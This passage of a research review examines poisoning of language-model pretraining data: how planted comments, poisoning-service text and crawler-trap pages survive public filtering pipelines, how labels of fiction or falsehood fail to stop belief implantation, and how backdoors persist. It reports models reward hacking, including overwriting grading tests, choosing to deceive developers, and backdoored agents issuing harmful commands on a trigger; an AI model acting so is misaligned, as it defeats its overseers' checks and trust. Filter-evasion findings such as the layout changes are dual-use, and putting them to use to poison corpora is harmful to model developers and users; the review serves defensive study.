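| English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three steps together let through 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent. The whole chain is then

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

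This is 0.13 percent, or about one crawled page in 750. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent. The difference is unexplained but small compared with the other uncertainties. The researchers also ran a deduplication filter on whole documents, but it didn't affect survival.

The filters would have removed most of the rejected pages even without the planted comments. They kept 7.2 percent of pages with their original comments and 5.5 percent of pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues say the replacement had no significant effect, but they report no statistical test, and the planted comments reduced the number of surviving pages by about a quarter. Still, whether a page survived depended mainly on the text around the comment, since 37 words are a small part of most pages. The filters remove an English comment below a German article because of the article's language, and they usually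 keep a comment below a well-written English article.

The estimate is probably too high for a real attempt. It counts every page with comments as open to planted text, but many sites require an account to comment. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues list 372,883 pages with comments, of which 84,429, or 23 percent, don't require an account. If the same share applied to their main sample, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03 percent. This correction is rough because the two sets of counts don't match, with the appendix listing twice as many pages with comments as the main sample has pages of any kind. The stored HTML also doesn't show whether a site has a spam filter, or a moderator who deletes such comments before the next crawl.

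Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13 percent with Wikipedia's 0.067 percent share of the documents in Dolma 3. However, their figure is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's is a share of documents in a finished corpus. The comparison also assumes a planted comment on every suitable page in the crawl, which no one could realistically manage. The 0.13 percent makes more sense as the chance that an attempt on one randomly chosen page succeeds. That chance would be lower if the developer had a language model rewrite the surviving pages, a step that removed about a third of planted opinions in a separate test. Even a low chance can matter if, as earlier work suggests, about 250 documents are enough to plant a trigger.

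Automated advertising doesn't reach the filters. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found that about 93 percent were empty placeholders and none contained an advertiser's text. When they rendered 10,000 of the pages, three quarters of the slots held a separate embedded page, and a crawler reading the main page can't extract text from it. Another 5.6 percent contained readable text, but it consisted of suggested search topics and stray program code. The study did not cover sponsored articles or advertisements that a site's owner places directly, so those may well reach a corpus.

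### The effect on small models

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted comments would change a model by training models on controlled amounts of them. For each of three pairs of competitors, such as Boeing and Airbus, they wrote 60 short exchanges that favoured one of the two for various reasons. They mixed 40 from each set into web text from Dolma 3 and kept 20 for testing. They added the exchanges after filtering, so this experiment did not test the filters.

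The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The test compared the probabilities each model assigned to a statement favouring one name, such as Boeing, over another and to the same statement with the names swapped. An unbiased model should give each version the higher probability about half the time. The largest model trained on clean text gave the higher probability to the version that matched the planted text 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.5 percent for the one trained with planted text at 0.1 percent of tokens.

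The researchers then turned every model into an assistant through instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and answers. This data contained no planted text. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's preference and that of a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Planted text 0.001%, before tuning | 0.001%, after tuning | Planted text 0.1%, before tuning | 0.1%, after tuning |
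|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the higher rate, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of its shift after instruction tuning, and the largest kept about 14 percent. The remaining shift in the larger models is hard to distinguish from noise, because the test used only 60 exchanges across the three pairs. Some of the loss may also be due to a difference in test format, because the researchers questioned each untuned model in the format of the planted text it had seen but used a standard chat format for the tuned ones.

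At the lower rate, the effect before tuning grew with model size, perhaps because the planted exchanges were repeated more often in the larger models' training data. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens of text per parameter, so at a fixed percentage, the larger models' data contained far more planted text. If an exchange is about 50 tokens long, each one appeared roughly 13 times in the smallest model's data at the lower rate and about 260 times in the largest model's. At the higher rate, each exchange appeared over a thousand times even in the smallest model's data, and the effect was about the same at every size.

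These rates are shares of tokens, while HALFLIFE estimates a share of pages. If 0.13 percent of a corpus's pages each contained one planted comment of 50 tokens, and pages averaged 1,000 tokens, planted text would make up 0.0065 percent of the tokens, which is within the range Graf and colleagues tested. At 0.01 percent, the largest model's preference shifted by 18.7 points before tuning and 3.3 points after.

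Most of the planted exchanges in these runs had labels marking who was speaking, which a developer could easily search for. When the researchers repeated the runs at the highest rate without the labels, the effect before tuning was almost as large. After tuning, it was 9.0 points in the smallest model and had disappeared in the largest. These results cover only mild commercial preferences in small models, and they measure changes in relative probabilities, which are a weaker effect than changes in the answers users see. Dangerous facts might behave differently, because ordinary instruction tuning includes little that would change a model's answers about them.

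### Text from a data-poisoning service

The text in *Anti-AI in the Wild* comes from tools already in use. Poison Fountain is a data-poisoning service that generates text and code with deliberate errors for crawlers to collect. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its makers as wanting to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The researchers also studied two crawler traps, Nepenthes and Iocaine, which lead a crawler through an endless series of generated pages to use up its time. Nepenthes writes its pages with a Markov generator, which picks each word from those that followed the preceding words in a sample text, so short stretches read normally but the whole makes no sense. Iocaine produces mostly titles and links.

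The researchers collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026, 968 of them text and 1,003 code. They generated 2,000 pages with Iocaine and two sets of 2,000 with Nepenthes, one imitating old books and the other web text. Then they rebuilt the FineWeb, C4 and DCLM pipelines from public descriptions and software and ran all the text through them, with several kinds of ordinary text for comparison.

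| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain, text only | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

Of the unfiltered pages that passed the language filter, 33.2 percent survived the FineWeb pipeline and 46.8 percent survived C4's. Compared with these English pages, the service's deliberately faulty text survived much less often under FineWeb and slightly more often under C4. Both pipelines kept a larger share of the faulty text than of all unfiltered pages, but much of that difference is due to language, because only 28 percent of the unfiltered pages were in English. DCLM kept one of the service's documents and about four unfiltered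 pages, which is too few to compare.

Gopher requires at least 80 percent of a document's words to contain a letter, and this rule caused 97 percent of the removals of the service's text. Most of that text imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the rule also removed nearly all of the genuine documentation. C4, which doesn't use Gopher's rules, kept about half of each.

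The FineWeb pipeline kept 13 percent of the service's documents overall but only 1.6 percent of the imitation documentation, so the rest, mostly imitation news, must have passed much more often. In a sample of 50 of the service's texts, 41 were imitation documentation. If the sample is typical, about 65 percent of the other texts must have passed, though the sample is too small for a precise figure. One of these other texts reports a rain delay in a baseball game between the Kansas City Royals and the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. The pipeline favors ordinary prose, which would probably help a short story pass too, whatever it contained.

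DCLM's low figure came from the other stages of its pipeline, which removed almost all of the service's text, including nearly all the documents that had already passed FineWeb's filters. The classifier favoured that text; when the researchers ran it alone, it rated 42.6 percent of the text above its threshold, compared with 11.2 percent of ordinary English pages. The FineWeb-Edu classifier likewise gave the service's text a slightly higher average score than FineWeb documents, 1.21 against 1.14, but both averages are far below its threshold of 3.

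A survival rate from one public pipeline is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, and probably a worse guide to the rate in a company's private system. Reflection AI, for example, first divided its web pages into general English, science, code and mathematics, and then filtered each group differently. Some of the rules for code removed a page only if its quality score was also low, and the mathematics pages went through no quality classifier. Such a system could keep genuine documentation that FineWeb's rules discard, but it might also keep imitations.

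### Faulty code that looks normal

*Anti-AI in the Wild* tested code separately, using the pipeline for StarCoder2, a family of language models for programming. That pipeline removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, files with very long lines and files with too few letters and digits. It kept 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 percent of unfiltered files from 104 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

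Three members of the research team checked 164 of the service's code documents by hand for functions that don't exist, real functions used wrongly, false statements and broken logic. They found at least one such defect in 66.5 percent of the documents. One program was supposed to save a value if there was one and otherwise record that it was missing, but it did the reverse. Its code was valid, and every function it called was real. The share of faulty documents was almost the same among those that passed the pipeline, at 65.2 percent.

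The researchers did not check ordinary GitHub code in the same way. It has bugs too, so the service's code adds less harm than 66.5 percent might suggest. In automatic checks of both, 99.7 percent of the service's code was syntactically valid, and its Python programs referred to nonexistent parts of the standard library about as often as ordinary GitHub programs did. The survival rate also applies only if someone puts the code into a public repository, because StarCoder2's developers collected repository files, not web pages.

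Even a language model that read every document would have missed many of the defects. Six models judged the same sample of text and code as the three human labelers, using the same criteria. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.92. Three of the models came close to the right overall share of faulty documents but flagged the wrong ones. A developer could use such a model to estimate how much of a source is faulty, but using it to decide which documents to remove would lead to many mistakes.

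### The effect of page format

The three pipelines removed almost everything from Nepenthes and Iocaine. FineWeb's extractor, Trafilatura, found no main text in 1,999 of Iocaine's 2,000 pages. Nepenthes text passed nearly all of Gopher's quality rules because it copies word sequences from real prose, which gives it normal word lengths and plenty of common words. FineWeb's own rules, C4's rule on closing punctuation and DCLM's quality classifier each removed most of the Nepenthes text.

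Pages from a third trap, which a blogger had built for his own website, passed the filters much more often. Common Crawl had stored 55 different pages from it, of which 69 percent survived the FineWeb pipeline and 64 percent survived C4's. The text also came from a Markov generator, so the researchers suspected that the layout made the difference. They rebuilt the layout, filled it with text from their own Markov generator and then changed one property at a time.

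This meaningless text survived the FineWeb pipeline 91.9 percent of the time in its original layout. Removing the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs cut survival to 16.4 percent, and splitting the text into shorter paragraphs cut it to 0.3 percent. Other changes affected survival under C4. Increasing the number of links on each page from 5 to 60 cut it from 49.2 to 28.6 percent, but had no effect under FineWeb, whose extractor discards lists of links.

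The C4 figures also depend on the text the generator learned from, Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man*. Much of the book is about sexual selection, so C4's word list removed around half of the pages. DCLM's classifier rejected every page in the original layout. When the researchers used modern web text as the generator's source, the survival rate under FineWeb rose to 96.7 percent, so FineWeb's high rate did not depend on Darwin's style.

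These differences are larger than any the two studies attribute to false or harmful content. Layout alone could therefore produce a 90-point gap in a test of framing.

### Poisoned and clean versions of the same text

Text from a data-poisoning service differs from ordinary web text in both content and style, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of each. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also used material from three published attacks in which each poisoned document has a clean counterpart. The first has 445 film reviews with a rare word inserted as a trigger. The second, TrojanPuzzle, has 180 pieces of code meant to make a programming assistant suggest insecure code. The third, SUDO, has 2,000 examples meant to make an assistant comply with any harmful request that contains a trigger.

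For each attack, the researchers compared the survival rates of poisoned and clean documents, both under the complete pipelines and under a sequence of individual filters. The largest difference was 6.4 percentage points.

| Attack | Individual filters in sequence | Complete pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −3.4 points | 0.0 |
| TrojanPuzzle | 0.0 | −3.3 to 0.0 |
| SUDO | +4.6 points | −5.9 to +6.4 |

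A minus sign means fewer poisoned documents survived. A perplexity filter, which removes text that a language model predicts poorly, such as a sentence with a strange word, caused all of the loss among the film reviews. None of the tested pipelines includes such a filter. It wouldn't have helped against Poison Fountain, because the service's text was easier to predict than typical FineWeb text.

SUDO comes closest to testing whether these pipelines respond to harmful content. Its clean versions contain brief refusals, and its poisoned versions replace them with fluent answers to the harmful requests. Gopher's rules accepted slightly more of the poisoned versions because some of the refusals were too short to pass. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave the two almost the same average score, 0.93 for the harmful answers and 0.95 for the refusals. When the researchers applied only Gopher's rules to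 TrojanPuzzle, the pass rate was also higher for the poisoned versions, by 8 to 10 points, because the inserted material lengthened documents that were otherwise too short.

The three attacks are meant for training a classifier, a code assistant and a finished chat model, not for pretraining, and their documents don't look like typical web pages. Comparing paired versions still gives better evidence than the survival rates of the service's text, because most of each document stays the same.

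### From the crawl to a released corpus

Text that passes a simulated pipeline may still never reach a real corpus, because a crawler has to find it first. *Anti-AI in the Wild* identified eight public addresses that Reddit users had described as serving this kind of generated text. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three of them, including 495 from Nepenthes and 14 from Poison Fountain. The other five yielded nothing, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers and in another because its text needed a browser to display. These amounts are tiny compared with the roughly two billion pages in a single monthly crawl. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl also contains content from the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, but presence in the raw crawl doesn't mean that a filtered corpus includes it.

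The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb, a released corpus, that came from two crawls in 2025. Those crawls had captured 36 pages from Nepenthes, and one of them appeared among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents searched. The page was Markov text, including a phrase about "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter had scored it 0.985 for English. Its timestamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second.

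One page is about what we would expect from the rebuilt pipeline, which kept 3.0 percent of the Nepenthes pages stored in the archive, since 3.0 percent of 36 is 1.1. A single page can't confirm that rate, but finding only one would be surprising if the true rate were many times higher. The search could not have found anything from Poison Fountain, because the newest crawl in that release of FineWeb dates from June 2025, about six months before the service appeared.

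## What a model learns from text framed as fiction or as false

The training formula doesn't determine whether a model that learns a passage framed as fiction or as false will treat its content as true in other contexts. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers took trained models and trained them further on invented claims labelled false or fictional.

### Documents marked as false

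In *Negation Neglect*, published in May 2026, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level programming textbook. They generated varied documents that presented each claim as true. They began and ended each document with several sentences warning that the content was false and that nobody should believe it. In a stricter version, they also put a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

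The researchers fine-tuned a large open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on the documents, using a separate copy for each claim. They then asked each copy 50 questions about its claim without showing it the documents. Some questions were open-ended, some were fill-in-the-blank, and some tested whether the model had learned more than a phrase to repeat. The belief rate is the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

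| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Documents marked false, shown in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuning on documents marked false | 88.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the same documents without the marks | 92.4% |

The model could interpret the marks, since it mostly rejected the claims when the marked documents were in its prompt. But fine-tuning on those documents increased its belief in the claims almost as much as fine-tuning on unmarked ones. The marks prevented only about 4 percent of the increase, and the extra reminders around each sentence made little difference. The team found the same effect in every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

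*Believe It or Not* (2025), an earlier study, found that clear signs of falsehood weakened an implanted belief only if the claim was egregious. One label stated that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. When asked, models identified these documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still strengthened the models' belief in the content.

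### Corrections and negation within a sentence

Mayne and colleagues tried two ways to make the warnings work. When they added the true version of events, such as the name of the sprinter who won the race, the belief rate was 39.9 percent, with the highest rates for the more plausible claims. They also wrote new documents that described a claim as a myth and negated it within the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win". For the two claims they tested this way, the belief rates were 0 and 7 percent.

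The training formula suggests why the position of the negation matters. If a warning precedes the sentence "Ed Sheeran won", training raises the probability of "won" after "Ed Sheeran". The warning is part of the context, but the model can reduce its loss without using it. If the sentence is "Ed Sheeran did not win", training instead raises the probability of "did not", so the model learns the negation as part of the text it predicts.

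The 7 percent came from a claim that Brennan Holloway, a person the researchers invented, was a dentist. After training on many sentences that denied it, the model also denied it in open-ended answers, but it still filled in blanks with "dentist". The researchers suspected that the repeated denials created an association between the name and the profession. To test this, they excluded dentistry-related words from the loss, so that the model still received them as context but did not learn to predict them. The belief rate fell to 1.6 percent.

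A fact-check that repeats a rumour in full and refutes it in a separate paragraph is more like the documents with corrections than those with negated sentences, so a model could learn part of the rumour from it. The filters described earlier would probably give it a similar score to a fact-check that negates the rumour within each sentence, because few of them distinguish a claim from its denial.

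### Labels for fiction and warnings about behaviour

The researchers also replaced the warnings with four other qualifiers, including one that labelled the claims as fictional and one that gave them a 3 percent probability of being true. They tested each qualifier both around the whole document and around every sentence that mentioned the claim. In a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the average belief rate rose from 12.0 percent to more than 97 percent in every case, including for documents labelled as fiction.

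These documents, however, presented a claim as fact, and only the added label called it fictional. A novel has characters, a plot and a style that differ from those of a news report, and a model might use these to keep the novel's content separate from fact. *Believe It or Not* offers some support for this, as one of its tests suggests that a model does not absorb a false claim if it treats the claim as pretence during training. A real story might lead a model to treat claims that way, even if a label alone does not.

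Mayne and colleagues saw a possible case of this in a model trained on documents about an invented earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When they asked what had happened in the city that year, the model often mentioned the earthquake in its reasoning but then dismissed it as fiction, for instance as the plot of the disaster film *San Andreas*. The documents had no label, and adding warnings to documents about other claims did not noticeably increase such responses. One co-author suggested, with low confidence, that a model needs an existing fictional setting to assign a claim to, and that a warning does not provide one. The same co-author later thought the training in these runs had probably been too weak, so the example is only suggestive.

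Warnings can also fail when the text demonstrates a behaviour. The team generated conversations in which an assistant behaved badly and began each one with a notice that the model should not respond this way. Qwen3-30B-A3B misbehaved about as often after training on these documents as after training on the same conversations without the notice. The effect was strongest on questions similar to the training conversations, and it did not occur in every model.

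### Two ways of predicting the same text

A model could predict these documents well and still treat the claim as false. Mayne and colleagues tested whether training can produce such a model, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they fine-tuned a model on both the documents with repeated warnings and 150 questions about the claim, with answers from the original model. Those answers either denied the eruption or did not mention it.

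This model learned to predict the documents while continuing to deny the eruption. Its loss on documents it had not trained on fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same value as for a model trained without the extra questions. The formula therefore favored neither result. In the second phase, the researchers continued training on the documents alone, and the belief rate quickly rose.

They conclude that the models are biased towards representing claims as true, but can't explain why. The bias was strongest for the most plausible claims. If it also affects accurate technical instructions, a fictional label might give even less protection, because such instructions fit with what else a model has learned. But the experiments measured answers about single claims, and a model would have to combine many facts correctly to explain a dangerous procedure.

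In another small experiment, not in the paper, the team put a paragraph describing the claim before each document and left that paragraph out of the loss. The model learned to predict whole documents without becoming any more likely to treat the claim as true, plausibly because it could copy the claim from the paragraph instead of storing it.

### Whether the result applies to pretraining

Models generally identify Harry Potter as a fictional character, although their training data contains many pages in which he is a wizard, with no reminder that this is invented. Several readers of the paper objected that if pretraining worked like these experiments, models might be expected to confuse fiction with fact much more often.

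The authors replied that many other documents make clear that Harry Potter is the subject of books and films, so the example can't show what a model would learn from the novels alone. They also described a run, left out of the paper, in which half the documents asserted a claim and the other half negated it within the sentence. One author recalled that the belief rate for the more egregious claims was close to zero. This suggests that plain statements elsewhere in a corpus can correct a false claim even if a warning attached to the claim does not. There may be no such statements about an obscure document, though there are thousands about a famous novel.

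The training method also differs. Mayne and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + BA

where B has r columns and A has r rows. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an addition with r = 64 has about 3 percent as many weights as W. Some readers wondered whether so small an addition can change a model's answers without properly integrating the new information. The results were stable for values of r up to 64, the highest that the training service allowed, and the authors would be surprised if training all the weights made a difference. They have not tested it.

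They were less certain about the effect of mixing these documents with other text. Fine-tuning on documents about a single claim repeats that claim in almost every training step, whereas a pretraining corpus spreads such documents among billions of others. They acknowledged that a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) or more widely spaced documents could change the result. Models may also have encountered too few documents of this kind to learn what the labels imply. They tried on a small scale to teach a model what the labels mean, with mixed or negative results.

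Retracted scientific papers offer a possible natural test, because publishers often leave the text online below a retraction notice. In rough early trials, some models repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. We would expect this if the models had learned the content and the notice separately. But the trials are inconclusive, because the training data may also include copies from before the retraction and articles discussing the paper.

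The experiments are therefore strong evidence about concentrated fine-tuning and weaker evidence about pretraining. The risk in pretraining is probably greatest for a claim that appears in many documents that frame it as fiction or as false, and rarely anywhere else.

### Text about how AI systems behave

*Alignment Pretraining* tested how text about AI systems, including science fiction, affects models trained from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. Each model then answered 4,174 questions in which an AI system had to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals.

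One model was trained on the keyword-filtered corpus described earlier, which contained almost no discussion of AI. For other models, the researchers generated documents in which AI systems in similar situations chose either the harmful or the acceptable action. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text. Because they included research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film summaries, the results can't separate the effect of the stories from that of the other documents.

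The researchers generated documents for 2,671 questions based on articles about AI, and set aside 1,503 questions based on textbooks to test whether any effect was more general. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action. The last column gives the results after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example conversations, and then preference optimization, which trains it to favour the better of two answers.

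| Text about AI in the training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after further stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Nearly all removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Harmful examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Harmful examples in the last 50 billion tokens | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Harmful examples in an extra final billion tokens | 74% | 68% | 46% |
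| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding harmful examples throughout training raised the rate of harmful choices on the article questions from 45 to 51 percent, but had no effect on the textbook questions. Each question offered two actions, and the researchers tested both orders, so a model with no preference would choose the harmful action half the time. The rise to 51 percent is therefore weak evidence that the model had come to favour harmful actions. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, so a second run might have given a slightly different figure.

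Adding harmful examples late had a much clearer effect, raising the rate well above 50 percent on both sets of questions with about a tenth as many tokens of those examples. After the further stages, these models still chose the harmful action about 10 points more often than the model trained on an ordinary amount of text about AI. The model trained on harmful examples throughout chose it less often than that baseline. The researchers suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to correct later, but they have no firm explanation.

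Good examples lowered the baseline rate the most, from 45 to 9 percent. Many described an AI system that considered the harmful action and rejected it. A developer who removed every document describing a plan for that action would lose these examples too. Good examples were more effective than removing text about AI, perhaps because a model trained without that text had learned little about how an AI system should act in these situations.

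The researchers also made two collections of stories with admirable AI or AI-like characters. One consisted of public-domain novels rewritten to include a friendly AI companion. Adding the stories late in training reduced harmful choices much less than the documents based on the test scenarios did. The researchers suggest that the stories had less effect because much of their text was about plot and setting, and because most took place in less serious situations than the test scenarios.

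This is some evidence that a model learns less from a behaviour when it appears in a long story, but the comparison changed the situations, length and subject as well as the form, and it covered only good behaviour. A fairer test would describe the same action in a story and in an article, then train a separate model on each.

A description of a behaviour can influence a model even if it includes no example to imitate. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, describes preliminary experiments at Anthropic with invented documents about Claude. One set discussed, but did not demonstrate, Claude's tendency to reward hack, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Training on this set raised the largest model's rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, while training on documents that said Claude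 never reward hacks lowered it to 3.5 percent. One of the other models showed no increase, and the researchers used far more text on the subject than an ordinary corpus would contain.

### What 250 documents can teach

The harmful examples in *Alignment Pretraining* totalled billions of tokens, or hundreds of millions in the late additions. A model can learn a much simpler behaviour from far less text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally without it. This kind of hidden response is called a backdoor.

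The models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and on double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work. With 250, it worked at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training text was

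420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

If the number of documents needed to poison a model stays the same as the corpus grows, larger corpora are no harder to poison. Earlier research suggested they would be, because it usually expressed the amount of poison as a percentage of the corpus. If the number is fixed, a filter needs very high recall. If someone placed 10,000 poisoned documents in a crawl, a filter that caught 97.5 percent of them would still leave 250.

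In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned others to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attacks' success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. These experiments started from partly or fully trained models, so only the gibberish result comes from complete pretraining runs.

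Gibberish is an unusually easy response to learn because almost any random sequence of tokens counts as a success. All 250 documents also teach the same association between the trigger and the response. To learn a complicated procedure, the model has to learn many facts and produce the right ones in the right order. If the 250 documents were split evenly among 50 facts, only five would cover each fact. Even if every document covered all 50, the model would still have to learn how the facts fit together. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more documents, so 250 is not a reliable estimate of how many it would take to teach weapons knowledge or a false account of history.

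They also did not place the poisoned text inside stories or warnings. Their result shows that a small number of documents can affect a model, but it is not evidence of how much such framing weakens the effect.

### What survives later training

The 250-document study did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had examined this with larger amounts of poison in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization on clean data.

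Three of the four planted behaviours were still measurable afterwards. When given a trigger, the models produced gibberish or repeated confidential text from their prompts. Planted preferences and false beliefs, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, also persisted and needed no trigger. For these, the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to a false statement and a true one, so the result doesn't show how often users would receive a false answer. The gibberish response persisted even when the poisoned text made up 0.001 percent of the tokens.

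The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably persist. The trigger still changed the models' responses, but often made them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too limited to learn such a complex pattern. The attack failed even with far more than 250 documents, which is another reason not to apply the gibberish result to complicated behaviour.

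Persistence also varied between later studies. In Graf and colleagues' experiments with planted comments, most of the commercial bias disappeared during instruction tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more durable backdoor in models trained to carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor made a model issue a particular harmful command when a trigger appeared, and it survived supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score.

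The effect increased with model size, up to the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. With one type of trigger, that model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on most test prompts. With another type, it did so on about one prompt in ten. With a few thousand poisoned documents, it did so on only one or two prompts in a hundred. These rates would be lower for a single attempt. The researchers tested only a fixed command and left open whether more flexible behaviour, such as adding a different flaw to each program, would also persist.

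Documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose generally had a more lasting effect than transcripts that demonstrated it. The researchers suggest that later training on conversations overwrites a demonstrated pattern of response more easily than a fact about what a situation requires. A filter that detects only transcripts of bad behaviour would miss the prose documents. However, these documents presented the rule as true, so the experiment does not show whether the effect would last if a character in a story stated the rule.

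At Anthropic, realistic later training removed most of the worst effects of the documents about reward hacking, including attempts to overwrite the tests that graded a program, but some weaker effects remained. Hu, Wright and colleagues also trained models on the documents and then on helpful conversations. These models showed very little reasoning about how to maximize reward. After further training on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, they showed much more of this reasoning than models that had never trained on the documents.

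## Defences: finer-grained filtering, rewriting and source checks

A developer who filters whole documents must either discard a long story that contains one dangerous paragraph or keep all of it. Filtering smaller units lets the developer remove the paragraph and keep the rest, and it stops the rest of the story from diluting the paragraph's score.

### Filtering line by line

C4's rules delete single lines based on simple features such as length and punctuation. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) instead used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, to judge each line of 20,000 FineWeb documents. The model processed up to 15 consecutive lines at a time, and either marked each line as clean or described what was wrong with it. After the researchers checked and grouped the descriptions, 86 percent of the 328,472 lines counted as clean and 0.74 percent as offensive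 or inappropriate. Most of the rest were stray formatting, citations, advertising and contact details.

The researchers trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to filter 10 billion tokens of FineWeb. Small models trained on the filtered text did better on a test of common sense than models trained on the original, and reached target scores sooner, even with up to 25 percent less text. The filtering was meant to improve the quality of the text, so these results don't show how well a line filter would find dangerous content.

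GPT-4o mini had the neighbouring lines for context, but the small classifier judges each line alone, so a story around a dangerous line can't lower that line's score. The classifier also can't detect harm that emerges only across several lines, such as a procedure in which each step looks innocent.

In testing, the classifier mislabelled 9 percent of the clean lines. It might mislabel more in fiction, because GPT-4o mini's most frequent labels for poor text included "informal language", "emotional content" and "incomplete sentence", all of which describe ordinary dialogue.

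Deleting a line also changes the context of the lines after it. Removing a harmful line leaves a small gap in the story, but the filter might instead delete the frame and keep the harmful line. "Legal disclaimer" was another frequent label, and a filter that treated a warning as a disclaimer would delete it and leave the passage below looking like plain fact. The model might have ignored the warning anyway, as in Mayne and colleagues' experiments with documents marked as false.

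### Filtering single tokens

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests the finest possible filter, which screens individual tokens. The two researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities.

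To label individual tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which respond to recognizable subjects. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of 600 medical features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of these features, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" rather than just the last word. They trained a much smaller classifier to predict these labels. Running it takes a small fraction of the computation needed for pretraining.

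They compared two ways of dropping the labelled tokens. Loss masking leaves a token in the text but takes it out of the training formula:

L = − Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model never learns to predict the medical tokens, but it still uses them as context for later ones. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model has no access to it.

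Suppose a character in a novel reads out a dangerous recipe and her brother laughs. Masking leaves the recipe visible to the model, which learns to predict the laugh from it and may also learn something about the recipe. Removal replaces the recipe with placeholders, which hides it completely but makes the scene less coherent. Masking can still be effective, as Mayne and colleagues found when they used it on dentistry-related words.

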